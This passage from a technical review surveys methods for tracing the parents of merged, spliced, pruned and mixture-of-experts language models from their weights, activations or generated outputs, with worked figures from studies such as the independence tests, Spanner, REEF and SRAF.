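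The Model Atlas, a later project by Horwitz and colleagues, uses a graph that allows a model to have several parents. When a model card lists a merge's parents, the algorithm copies them. Otherwise it predicts one parent from weight distances and upload dates. It recovered 79% to 85% of links in three families, and ignoring the recorded merge parents lowered that share by 0.3 to 3.8 percentage points. The difference reflects how much documentation helps, since the algorithm cannot discover an undocumented second parent. Horwitz and colleagues describe links with several parents as "largely unexplored".

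They also found that sibling models can be closer to each other than to their parent, for example when someone trains several versions with slightly different settings. A merge's nearest neighbour may therefore be a sibling of the true parent.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, build trees without looking at weights. Their method, TRACE, measures how much more probable the training examples for each task are under one model than under another. A child should improve on its parent at one task and stay about the same on the rest. The main version scores each possible parent as the largest gain minus the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger. It found the right parent for 74% of models when given the training examples, and for 56% when given similar examples that the models had not seen.

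Ogawa and colleagues exclude merging and assume that no model in the family is missing. Suppose a merge of a mathematics model and a summarization model keeps 60% of each parent's gain. Compared with the mathematics model, the merge gains 0.6 in summarization and loses 0.4 in mathematics, so the mathematics model scores 0.2 as a parent, whereas an ordinary parent would score 1. The base model scores 0 because the merge gains equally on two tasks. TRACE would probably attach the merge to one of its parents and miss the other, and only the low score would indicate the error.

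A tree drawn from output similarity can also fail to show that one model is the ancestor of another. *PhyloLM* (2024) puts every model at the tip of a branch, even models that are ancestors of others in the tree. Its tree correctly showed the relations among five Mistral models that had no descendants in the set, but it could not show Mistral 7B as their ancestor.

### Networks with several parents

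Biologists face the same problem with hybrid species and draw networks instead of trees. *Advances in Computational Methods for Phylogenetic Networks in the Presence of Hybridization* (2018) defines a reticulation node as a point in the network with two parents and one child. *Using hybridization networks to retrace the evolution of Indo-European languages* applies the idea to languages. In its model, a hybrid language gets a proportion $\alpha$ of its vocabulary from its closest ancestor and $1-\alpha$ from a more distant one, as Pennsylvania Dutch did by borrowing words. These proportions resemble each parent's share in a merged model.

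Biological methods don't transfer directly to merged models, because a biological hybrid inherits its material in pieces. One gene may come from one parent and the next from the other, so trees built from different genes differ, and many network methods look for those differences. In a weighted average, every weight blends all the parents in the same proportions, so analyses of different parts of the model tend to give the same result. DARE and TIES are closer to the biological case, since only one parent's change may survive at a given position. Solís-Lemus (2026), in *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks*, identifies two concerns that have shaped the biological methods: whether the data can distinguish between possible networks, and whether the computation can handle large datasets. Both concerns also apply to inferring the ancestry of merged models.

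The f3 test from population genetics should transfer well to models. It detects a mixed population by checking whether its gene frequencies lie between those of two others. The inspector would instead measure the cosine between the directions from the suspect model to two candidate parents. The cosine is about 0.5 when the suspect is an ordinary fine-tune and the candidates are unrelated siblings with task vectors of similar length. It is −1 when the suspect is an exact merge of the two candidates, and −0.5 when it is an equal merge of those two and a third model. A clearly negative value would therefore be evidence of merging, even if a third parent were missing from the list. Later changes to a merged model weaken this signal, and in an equal merge of two, the cosine turns positive once those changes are longer than 71% of a parent's task vector. Nearly identical parents could also hide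 the signal.

Some tools already draw networks of models. Bin Adil and Aamir's public map of 55 models shows merges with each parent's estimated share. Stemma can trace a whole family, but NagaYu has not yet scored its accuracy on complete networks and advises treating the output as a ranked list of possibilities for a person to check. The largest networks come from documents instead of weights. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) used public records to connect 2,526 models, datasets and other components, and found 409 direct and indirect ancestors for Olmo 3 Instruct. Networks like this could supply candidates for a weight test, but many of the ancestors contributed data or judgements rather than weights.

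### A blind test with missing parents

Blind tests would show how reliably these tools identify parents. An independent group would make the merges, keep the recipes secret and give each team several candidate lists for the same model. One list would include every true parent, while others would omit a parent, replace it with its sibling or its own parent, or contain no true parents. The test set should also include ordinary fine-tunes and merges with further training, because both can contain changes that look like they came from a missing parent.

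For each list, the teams would report the parents they could identify, a combined share for any models too similar to separate, and the share they could not assign to any model. The organizers would count wrongly named parents separately from missed ones and check whether the unassigned share grew when they removed a parent. They should report results separately for lists with substituted relatives, where a tool is most likely to implicate the wrong developer.

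## Whether tests can trace spliced layers and changed depth

A test can fail if the builder moved the parents' layers, even when the right parents are among the candidates. Most weight tests compare each layer of the suspect model with the layer at the same position in each candidate. This works for averages, SLERP, TIES and DARE, which leave every layer in its place. It also works for a splice that takes layers 1 to 14 from one parent and 15 to 28 from another without moving them. Regressing each layer separately would give the first parent a share of 1 up to layer 14 and 0 after it. But many splices skip or repeat layers, so a parent's layer 10 may become layer 26 of the merged model.

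SOLAR 10.7B shows the problem. Its developers used depth up-scaling to turn a 32-layer model into one with 48 layers. By the formula given earlier, they must have removed eight layers from each of the two copies, which gives this arrangement:

| SOLAR's layers | Layers of the original model |
|---|---|
| 1–24 | 1–24 |
| 25–48 | 9–32 |

Comparing layers by number would match SOLAR's first 24 layers correctly. It would then compare SOLAR's layer 25 with the original model's layer 25, even though SOLAR's layer 25 came from layer 9. SOLAR's last 16 layers would have no counterpart in the original model.

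When Bin Adil and Aamir ran modelDNA on SOLAR, the tool returned NO_MATCH and reported that the layer counts differed. It skips layer comparisons whenever two models differ in depth, because readers could mistake a low score for evidence that the models are unrelated. That is sensible, but readers could misread NO_MATCH in the same way. INSUFFICIENT, another of the tool's verdicts, would describe the result better.

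### Testing whether two models are independent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that can also work on single layers. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, which is true if each model began training from its own random initialization. Separately initialized models therefore count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other's outputs.

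The basic test relies on the hidden units in a layer's MLP having no natural order. Random initialization is equally likely to produce the units in any order, and standard training methods treat every position alike. Training could therefore just as easily have produced the same model with its units shuffled, along with their connections. A second model trained independently should resemble the original order no more than a shuffled one, but in a fine-tune, unit 500 still resembles unit 500 of the base model.

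The inspector measures the similarity of the two models, then measures it again for $T$ shuffled copies of one of them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original}}{T+1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and an independent pair has exactly a 1% chance of getting it (if ties are broken at random). This holds for any measure of similarity and however the second model was made, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the second model's maker. It does require that the first model's training treated all units alike, which would not be true if, say, the learning rate depended on a unit's position.

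Shuffling whole models many times is slow, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut, called the order test here. It pairs each unit in one layer with a similar unit in the other, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It then checks whether the paired units are in the same order. If unit $i$ is paired with unit $\pi(i)$ and the layer has $h$ units, the rank correlation is

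$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

If the units of a five-unit layer pair, in order, with units 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 of another layer, the correlation is 0.9. Unrelated layers pair at random, so their correlation is close to zero. An MLP in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, and with that many, the correlation from random pairing has a standard deviation of only about 0.01. A correlation of 0.05 would therefore be strong evidence of a relationship.

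To combine the layers, the test uses Fisher's method:

$$X = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln p_\ell$$

Shuffling one layer's units doesn't affect any other layer, so if two models are independent, their p-values are independent across layers, and $X$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. Combining layers can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. If each of 32 layers has a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value is about 0.00000002.

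### The Llama and Miqu results

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 69 related pairs and 141 unrelated ones. Every related pair had a p-value of at most about $10^{-308}$, the smallest number the software could represent. This held even for Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens and has a low plain cosine similarity with Llama 2 7B. Four unrelated models had p-values between 0.16 and 0.60 against Llama 2 7B. The tiny p-values do not give the real chance of a mistake, because a mislabelled file is far more likely than they suggest.

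The team also trained two models with the same design on the same data, starting from different random weights. At four points in training, the order test on the weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so similar training did not make the models look related.

They also tested Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, against Llama 2 70B. The p-value was again the smallest the software could report, whereas the p-values for Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B were 0.571 and 0.539. This evidence, drawn only from the weights, supports the statement by Mistral's chief executive that Miqu started from Llama 2.

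Rejecting independence shows that two models share ancestry, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it does not show whether one was fine-tuned from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. The test would reject independence between a same-family merge and its base model, its parents and every other fine-tune in the family, including those that contributed nothing to the merge. For example, any merge that contains Miqu would test as related to all the descendants of Llama 2 70B.

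The combined p-value also doesn't measure how much of a model is inherited. For unrelated 32-layer models, $X$ averages 64. One inherited layer with a p-value of $10^{-300}$ adds about 1,380, which is enough to reject independence for the whole model. The test is therefore good at detecting a splice, as long as some inherited layer keeps its original position. To learn what went into the splice, the inspector has to look at individual layers. The rejection would be more informative if the parents came from different families, because the splice would then be related to both.

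### Comparing every layer with every other layer

The order test fails if someone shuffles the hidden units after copying a model. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that doesn't depend on the original order. In the kind of MLP that Llama and many other models use, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and combines the two results by multiplication. A shuffle that keeps the model working should have to move both sets together. The test has four steps:

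1. Run text through both models and record each hidden unit's gate and up values.
2. Pair the units of two layers by the similarity of their gate values.
3. Pair them again, using only their up values.
4. Measure how well the two pairings agree.

If unit 7 pairs with unit 812 on the gate values and again on the up values, the agreement suggests that the two units share an origin. Between unrelated layers, the two pairings should agree only by chance. Rotating Llama 2 7B's internal coordinates disguised the model without changing its outputs. After the rotation, the order test gave 0.517 and the older HuRef scores fell to about 0.1, similar to those of unrelated models, but the new test still gave a value at the software's limit.

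It also works on layers of different widths, so an inspector can compare every layer of one model with every layer of another to make a layer map. Zhu and colleagues did this for models that their developers had made by pruning larger ones:

| Smaller model | Layers traced | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 of 28 | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 of 16 | Llama 3.1 8B, layers 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 31 and 32 |
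| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | 32 of 32 | Llama 2 7B, every layer |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | 23 of 24 | Llama 2 7B, layers 1–8, 10, 12, 16–22, 25, 27–29, 31 and 32 |
| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B Depth | 16 of 16 | Llama 3.1 8B, layers 1–15 and 32 |

Meta seems to have removed every sixth layer, starting from layer 11, to make the 3B model. For the 1B model, Meta kept every third layer of the parent model from 6 to 21, but layers 12, 13 and 14 of the 1B model are untraced. Continuing the pattern gives parent layers 24, 27 and 30 as their likely sources, though an inspector should label this as a guess from the spacing.

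Comparing many layers makes chance matches more likely. For the Llama 3.2 maps, the team counted a match when the score was below 0.0001. The 3B comparison involved 896 pairs of layers, so if the scores behave like p-values, chance alone should produce about 0.09 matches. Comparing a 48-layer suspect with twenty 32-layer candidates would involve 30,720 pairs and should produce about three false matches at the same threshold. Keeping the chance of any false match below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.0000016. Some genuine matches would easily meet it, since every match for Minitron and the larger Sheared-LLaMA was below $10^{-90}$.

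### Parts of Mistral 7B in StripedHyena

StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model whose developers took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues applied the order test to its individual matrices. In the first layer, the p-value was about $10^{-189}$ for the attention query matrix and $10^{-114}$ for the value matrix. For the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, it was about $10^{-16}$. The gate and up matrices of the MLP had p-values of 0.517 and 0.716, so they show no sign of coming from Mistral.

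The team concluded that the two models probably share their embeddings and some attention matrices. Tracing a splice may therefore require comparing individual matrices within each layer. But the third MLP matrix had a p-value of about $10^{-79}$, which is hard to explain if the other two are new, since a builder who copied an MLP would normally copy all three. The p-values are also not independent, so the team did not combine them.

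### The loss of exact guarantees

The test that compares gate and up pairings has not been proven to give valid p-values. Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that nobody can shuffle the gate weights without shuffling the up weights in the same way, and they cannot list every possible disguise. In their experiments, the scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, and every related pair scored near zero. An accuser could therefore say that a near-zero score is very unusual for unrelated models, but could not guarantee the false positive rate.

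A match may not prove that anyone copied a layer's weights either. In one experiment, the team replaced an MLP in Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, with a randomly initialized one of twice the width and trained it to reproduce the original's outputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and every replacement still matched the corresponding Llama 2 layer, with scores from about $10^{-26}$ to $10^{-614}$. The team reasonably presents this as robustness to a determined evader, but it also means the test can detect layer-by-layer imitation in an MLP that inherited no weights. Ordinary distillation from outputs is a looser form of imitation and may not produce a match. An inspector who needs proof of copying should compare the weights of the matched layers directly.

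### Aligning layers in order

Wang and colleagues compare models of different depths by finding the best alignment between their layers. They compare the singular values of every layer in one model with those of every layer in the other. An algorithm then matches each layer of the shorter model to one in the longer model, keeping the layers in order and applying a penalty for each layer it skips. On this test, Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B, an expanded model, scored 0.976 against Mistral 7B, while two unrelated models scored 0.008 and 0.058.

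The path is less suitable for mapping a splice. It would match each of the original 32 layers to only one layer in SOLAR, although 16 of them appear twice. It also cannot represent a splice that puts layer 20 before layer 5. Because each comparison tests one candidate at a time, a high score would not show which layers came from another parent.

### How Spanner measures distance

Spanner, Ritch's weight-based distance, avoids aligning layers at all. The calculation has five steps:

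1. Absorb each layer's scaling factors into the neighbouring matrices, so that equivalent models have the same numbers.
2. Find the tokens that all the models being compared have in their vocabularies.
3. Describe each attention block and each MLP by how it relates these tokens to one another.
4. Compress each description into a long list of numbers, the block's fingerprint.
5. Treat the fingerprints as directions, and measure how much the space spanned by one model's fingerprints overlaps with the other's.

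The distance $D$ is an angle:

$$\cos D = \frac{\text{overlap}}{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the numbers of independent directions in the two models. For unchanged layers, the overlap is the number of directions they share. Duplicating a layer adds no new direction, so the distance should stay at zero. If a builder removes four layers from a 28-layer model, the remaining 24 still lie within the original space, and

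$$D = \arccos\frac{24}{\sqrt{24 \times 28}} = 0.388$$

Ritch measured exactly this value. The table shows the results for models built from Qwen3-1.7B, whose base and instruction-tuned versions are 0.287 apart.

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Eight layers duplicated | 0.0000004 from the original |
| Four of 28 layers removed | 0.388 from the original |
| Splice of 14 layers from each version | 0.156 from instruct, 0.242 from base |
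| Equal average or SLERP of the two versions | 0.143–0.146 from each |
| Instruct task vector added to base at 1.5 times its strength | 0.148 from instruct, 0.430 from base |
| TIES merge with three fine-tunes | 0.183–0.225 from each parent |
| DARE merge with 90% of changes dropped | 0.77–0.81 from each parent |

Unrelated models are usually about 1.568 apart, just below the maximum of 1.571. All the merges and splices in the table are clearly related to their parents. Before any further training, a depth up-scaled model like SOLAR would have a distance of zero from the original, whereas modelDNA reports no match. But with a distance of zero, the test couldn't detect the change in depth.

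The splice is closer to the instruct version, even though each version supplied 14 layers, because the builder used the instruct embeddings. Spanner uses the embeddings to describe every layer, so changing them affects all the fingerprints. Replacing only the base model's embeddings with the instruct ones moved it 0.199 from the base, which accounts for 48% of the squared distance between the two versions. The splice's squared distance from the base is 71% of that total. Reading this 71% as the instruct version's share of the layers would greatly overstate the true share, which is half.

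The distance also cannot show which merge recipe was used, because the splice's two distances are close to those for averages and TIES merges. Spanner ignores the order of the layers, so it cannot map them to their parents. Splices of unrelated parents may be even harder to trace. If each parent supplied 14 of 28 layers, the formula would give a distance of about 1.05 from both, but one parent's layers would be described through the other's embeddings and might no longer be recognizable.

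Long training after splicing could hide the relationship too. For nine models with continued pretraining, the median distance from the original was 1.441, already close to the value for unrelated models. Ritch also followed two Pythia-410M training runs that began from identical weights. The runs were 1.46 apart after 4,000 steps and 1.55 apart after 143,000. Weights change fastest early in training, so a finished model should drift more slowly. However, SOLAR's developers trained it further after stacking the layers.

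Tests can trace individual layers between two models even when the overall distance makes them look unrelated. Spanner measured such a distance, 1.565, between Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, but Zhu and colleagues still traced 13 of the 1B model's 16 layers to the 8B model.

### Counting layers to estimate shares

The methods return different kinds of answers for a splice:

| Method | Result | Main limitation for splices |
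|---|---|---|
| modelDNA | No decomposition if the depth has changed | Needs layers in their original positions |
| Order test | Related or not | Compares layers with the same number |
| Gate and up pairing | A layer map | No exact guarantee, and needs a suitable MLP |
| Alignment of singular values | One similarity score | Follows layers forward and uses each only once |
| Spanner | A distance | Ignores order and repetition |

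Only the layer map leads directly to shares. If $n_X$ of the suspect's $n$ layers come from parent X, then

$$\text{share}_X = \frac{n_X}{n}$$

A 40-layer splice with 24 layers from X and 16 from Y is 60% X and 40% Y. Repeated layers count each time they appear, so SOLAR would be 100% from one parent even though it has only 32 distinct source layers. Layers without a match belong in a separate category. For Llama 3.2 1B, the map supports attributing at least 81% to Llama 3.1 8B and leaves 19% undetermined. Embeddings also need their own entry because they are not part of any layer and can make up much of a small model.

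This works when the parents come from different families. In a same-family splice, a layer from one fine-tune would also match the same layer in the base model and in every other fine-tune. The map would show the layer's original position but not which parent it came from.

An inspector could find a layer's parent by combining the map with the regression described earlier. Suppose layer 25 of the suspect matches layer 9 of the family. The inspector subtracts the base model's layer 9 from the suspect's layer 25 and fits the remainder to the candidates' task vectors for layer 9. If the layer came whole from one parent, that parent should have a share of 1 and the others 0. Intermediate values would suggest that the builder averaged models before splicing. The regression should be precise enough, since its errors on NeuralPipe's attention layers were small and here it only has to distinguish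 1 from 0. It would fail for any layer that the candidates' training had barely changed. No study cited here has tested this combination on a splice.

### Mixtures of experts built from fine-tunes

A mixture of experts changes a model's width instead of its depth, and each expert's entire MLP may come from a different fine-tune. Ritch measured distances of only 0.006 to 0.047 for a mixture assembled from four Qwen3-0.6B models. Spanner adds the hidden units of all the experts together and ignores the router, so these distances confirm the mixture's family but don't show which model each expert came from.

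Attention blocks are useful for tracing ancestry because builders often keep them when they add experts. Camelidae-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model built from Llama 2 7B, had a plain cosine similarity of 0.02 with it, but scored 0.976 when the singular values of the two models' attention matrices were compared. Wang and colleagues found that the singular values of MLP matrices also separate related models from unrelated ones, but considered them less reliable for mixtures because experts replace the original MLPs.

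A high score on this test is not enough to support an accusation. In the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, the test gave a similarity of 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14B, but Wang and colleagues said they would need further evidence to confirm a link. Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B also scored 0.78 in their results, even though the two models come from different developers. Wang and colleagues also chose the thresholds for their main benchmark using the same 55 pairs on which they reported accuracy.

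To identify the parents of an assembled mixture, an inspector could treat each expert as a separate MLP, subtract the base model's MLP for that layer, and compare the result with the candidates' task vectors. If four fine-tunes supplied one expert each per layer, each fine-tune would account for 25% of the expert weights. The attention blocks would need a separate test because all the experts share them, and they may come from a single parent or from an average of the parents.

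### The missing benchmark of splices

None of the work cited here tests these methods on a labelled set of language models spliced from several parents. The closest test is by Thakur and Khoury, who copied 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 blocks from one small network into an unrelated 16-block network, giving 20 splices with known proportions. Their score had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the number of copied blocks, slightly below the 0.98 for plain cosine similarity. But they counted a network as related only if at least eight blocks were copied, so a network with a quarter of its blocks from the reference was labelled unrelated. Their method also requires the two networks to have the same depth and width, and they describe no training after the blocks were copied. The maps of pruned Llama models cover full-sized language models, but each of those models has only one known source of weights.

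A useful set of test models would include splices of two and three parents, within one family and across families, with some layers skipped, repeated or out of order. For each recipe, the researchers would make versions with different parents' embeddings. Making these models takes almost no compute, because stacking layers involves no training.

The part that takes more compute is training some of the splices afterwards, as SOLAR's developers did, and saving copies during training. Cross-family splices would probably need this training before they worked at all. For each copy, the researchers would record how many layers a test assigned to the correct parent and position, how many it assigned wrongly, and how many it left unassigned. They could then see whether a layer map fails gradually, as it seems to in Llama 3.2 1B, and whether layers near the joins between parents become untraceable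 first, since those probably have to change most to work with the layers now next to them.

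## What can be learned when the weights are withheld

A developer who offers a model as a service may refuse to share its weights, and an owner who planted no mark in their own model has no secret question with which to test the suspect. An inspector may still be able to record the suspect's activations while it runs on the developer's machines, obtain the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, or at least read its answers. The candidate parents' weights are often public, so the inspector may lack only the suspect's. All three kinds of access can help identify a merge's family, but the evidence that they can identify its individual parents is much weaker.

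### Comparing activations

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, run the same 200 questions through two models and record the internal values at the eighteenth layer. They can't compare these values directly, because the models may order their units differently or have different widths. Instead, they build a table for each model showing how similar its internal values are for every pair of questions. If both models treat questions 7 and 31 as alike and questions 7 and 90 as different, those entries will agree. The final score, called centered kernel alignment (CKA), is the cosine between the two tables $K$ and $L$ after centering each one on zero:

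$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

*AttnDiff* applies CKA to attention, which is how strongly each word draws on earlier ones. The test uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It measures how attention shifts between the two prompts in each pair and summarizes the shift in each attention head with three singular values.

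Both teams tested EvoLLM-JP, which merges three Mistral fine-tunes, and FuseLLM-7B, which started from Llama 2 7B's weights and learned from the outputs of MPT and OpenLLaMA. The last column shows an older test based on token probabilities, discussed below.

| Merged model | Source | Weight cosine | REEF | AttnDiff | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLLM-JP | Shisa Gamma 7B | 0.9992 | 0.9635 | 0.9726 | 0.9933 |
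| EvoLLM-JP | WizardMath 7B 1.1 | 0.9990 | 0.9526 | 0.9561 | 0.9999 |
| EvoLLM-JP | Abel 7B 002 | 0.9989 | 0.9374 | 0.9996 | 0.9999 |
| FuseLLM | Llama 2 7B | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.9962 | 0.9999 |
| FuseLLM | OpenLLaMA | 0.0194 | 0.6713 | 0.7953 | 0.0100 |
| FuseLLM | MPT 7B | 0.0000 | 0.6200 | 0.7851 | 0.0000 |

All three parents of EvoLLM-JP score above 0.93 on both activation tests. But neither test includes a Mistral fine-tune from outside the merge, which might score just as high. Zhang and colleagues' results for another family suggest that it would. Vicuna and WizardMath, two fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, have CKA scores of 0.9985 and 0.9979 with that base model. Because CKA is a cosine, these scores correspond to angles of 3.1 and 3.7 degrees. The angle between the two fine-tunes is therefore at most 6.9 degrees, so their CKA with each other is at least 0.992. That is higher than EvoLLM-JP's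 score with any of its parents, even though neither fine-tune is a parent of the other.

The scores don't indicate shares either. Abel has the lowest REEF score of the three parents and the highest AttnDiff score.

Zhang and colleagues also report scores of 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991 for three sources of FuseChat-7B, which was also trained on other models' outputs. The same three numbers appear in the same order among their results for pruned models, so one set is probably a copying error.

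### High scores between unrelated models

Later work casts doubt on the FuseLLM results, in which activation tests seem to find two sources, OpenLLaMA and MPT, that a weight test misses. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* repeated the two activation tests, REEF and AttnDiff, on 56 models from seven families. With a cutoff of 0.5 for relatedness, REEF rejected none of the 672 unrelated pairs and AttnDiff rejected 28.6%. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.728 on REEF and 0.751 on AttnDiff. In the FuseLLM results, OpenLLaMA and MPT scored below the average for unrelated pairs on REEF and only slightly above it on AttnDiff.

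Part of the problem is statistical. With 200 questions and 8,192 internal values per question, two sets of random numbers have a CKA of 0.976. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each set's table of similarities between questions contains little except every question's similarity to itself, and the two tables match. A corrected formula lowers the score to 0.001. But seven separately pretrained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another under the corrected formula. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, which suggests that training makes models' internal values more alike.

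These results are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' own results, where unrelated models averaged 0.22 on the same layer and the same kind of questions. The two studies used mostly different models, which may explain some of the gap. The 0.5 cutoff also puts AttnDiff at a disadvantage, because its related pairs averaged 0.988 in the retest and a higher cutoff would reject more unrelated models. REEF does poorly even without a fixed cutoff. On the benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs described earlier, Ritch lists REEF with an AUROC of 0.778 and a detection rate of 30% at a 1% false positive rate.

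The paper that reports the retest proposes a replacement called TrFP, which compares how much each layer changes the internal values passing through the model. TrFP classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. EvoLLM-JP's three parents scored between 0.80 and 0.81, well above the unrelated average of 0.248 but too close together to rank.

### Refusal directions

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model using its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, average the model's internal values for each group, and take the direction from one average to the other. They then combine the directions from the middle layers into a single fingerprint. The method requires access to the internal values, so it is an activation test despite the word "behavioral" in the title.

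Merges had cosines of 0.67 to 0.79 with their base models, while separately trained models had cosines close to zero. The test identified the correct family for all 76 derived models, including the merges, but it did not distinguish relatives within a family. One merge, MistLlama, scored 0.779 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and between 0.726 and 0.775 with a compressed copy, an adapter and a fine-tune from the same family. Removing a model's refusals lowered its score to about 0.5, so merging with such a model might also weaken the fingerprint.

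### When activations give away the weights

Complete recordings of activations would give the inspector much more than these tests use. Each matrix in a model turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $y = Wx$. An inspector who records both sides for enough different inputs can solve for $W$:

$$W = YX^{-1}$$

The columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the recorded inputs and outputs. Recovering a matrix with 4,096 inputs takes at least 4,096 independent input vectors, and each token of text supplies one vector. Rounding would increase the amount of text needed, especially to detect the small changes from fine-tuning. With enough text, the inspector could recover the matrix and estimate the parents' shares by the regression described earlier. A developer who wants to keep the weights secret would therefore have to release only a summary, such as REEF's table of similarities between questions.

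An inspector who gets only a summary should keep the prompts private. In a test on Gemma 2 models, AttnDiff trained a model to evade detection on 12 of 60 prompt pairs. The model's score on those pairs fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but its score on 60 new pairs was still 0.991.

### Comparing generated text

*PhyloLM* measures how differently two models continue a fixed set of prompts, using ideas from population genetics. Ritch ran it on 128 mathematics prompts, collecting 32 five-token continuations of each, and compared the results with Spanner, a distance computed from the weights. The two distances use different scales, so the numbers below can be compared only within a column.

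| Relationship | Pairs | Median weight distance | Median output distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge and parent | 32 | 0.146 | 0.219 |
| Fine-tune and parent | 59 | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Continued pretraining | 9 | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Unrelated, same laboratory | 3,807 | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated, different laboratories | 2,625 | 1.568 | 1.159 |

On both measures, the merges are about as close to their parents as ordinary fine-tunes are. This closeness helps to establish that two models are related, but it can't show that one of them is a merge. The 32 pairs come from only 11 merged models, so they are weaker evidence than 32 independent pairs would be.

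The last two rows show how closely unrelated models from one laboratory resemble each other. Shared training data and methods could produce this resemblance without any copying. An inspector who suspects one company of using another's model should therefore include rival models from the same laboratory as controls.

Comparing outputs can also reveal relationships that a weight distance misses. After continued pretraining, for example, the output distance was still well below the values for unrelated models. But the output test was much less reliable overall. In a separate comparison of 83 parent-child pairs with unrelated models from other laboratories, at a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 66% of the related pairs, while the weight test detected 99%.

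Telling a merge's parents from their siblings requires separating close relatives, and it is uncertain how well the output test can do this. Ritch took sets of three models from the same family and checked whether the two closest relatives had the smallest distance between them. The output test succeeded 88.9% of the time in one collection but 34.1% in another, about what guessing would achieve.

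### Testing agreement against controls

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for descent by comparing the first tokens of the models' answers. They choose short random prompts without an obvious continuation and calculate the proportion on which the suspect model and the candidate parent give the same token. Because any two models sometimes agree, they also compare the suspect with a set of unrelated control models. They report descent only if the candidate agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

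On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of the real ones. The headline figures include no separate result for merges. Li and colleagues ran the test on their own collection, where it found 146 of 160 derived models, none of them merges, and made one false match in 2,400 unrelated pairs.

A merge would probably pass this test against its base model, because the controls come from outside the family. For the same reason, it could pass against a sibling that contributed nothing to it. Adding siblings to the controls would make the test more specific, but the inspector would have to leave out the other true parents. If A and B are both parents, and the merge agrees with A on 70% of prompts and with B on 65%, B fails whenever A is a control.

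### Prompts that only one family answers

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, search for text that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer to a simple question. To find text that still works after the model is changed, they search on Llama 2 7B and a pruned relative together, using two prompt formats. They also put the text in the cells of a table, where a filter is less likely to flag odd strings of words. For comparison, they search on Llama 2 7B alone as a stand-in for TRAP.

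The prompts were tested on eight kinds of merge between Llama 2 7B and WizardMath-7B. The Breadcrumbs and DELLA methods also discard some of the task vector's changes before merging.

| Model | Success, search on one model | Success, joint search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78% | 98% |
| WizardMath-7B before merging | 30% | 58% |
| Task arithmetic | 58% | 94% |
| TIES | 38% | 80% |
| Breadcrumbs | 42% | 80% |
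| Breadcrumbs with TIES | 46% | 80% |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 24% | 52% |
| DARE with TIES | 26% | 62% |
| DELLA | 18% | 54% |
| DELLA with task arithmetic | 18% | 60% |
| FuseLLM-7B | 50% | 88% |

The joint search helps in every case. However, WizardMath gives the chosen answer 58% of the time even before merging (second row), and four of the eight merges score about the same, between 52% and 62%. For these four, a positive result shows only that the model belongs to the Llama 2 family.

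These merges are also an easy case, because one parent is the base model of the other. Apart from the effects of dropping or rescaling, such a merge is WizardMath with a weaker task vector. Testing on it can't show whether the prompts would separate two fine-tunes of the same base. The false-positive checks don't test this either, because they used nine models from outside the Llama 2 family. FuseLLM's 88% is likewise evidence of descent from Llama 2, but not from OpenLLaMA or MPT.

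### Why outputs confuse merging with distillation

Distillation can pass on a parent's behaviour without its weights. If a distilled model gave every possible answer with the same probability as a merge, no test of outputs could distinguish the two, however many prompts it used. A test that correctly identified 90% of such merges as containing a parent's weights would also misidentify 90% of the distilled models that matched them.

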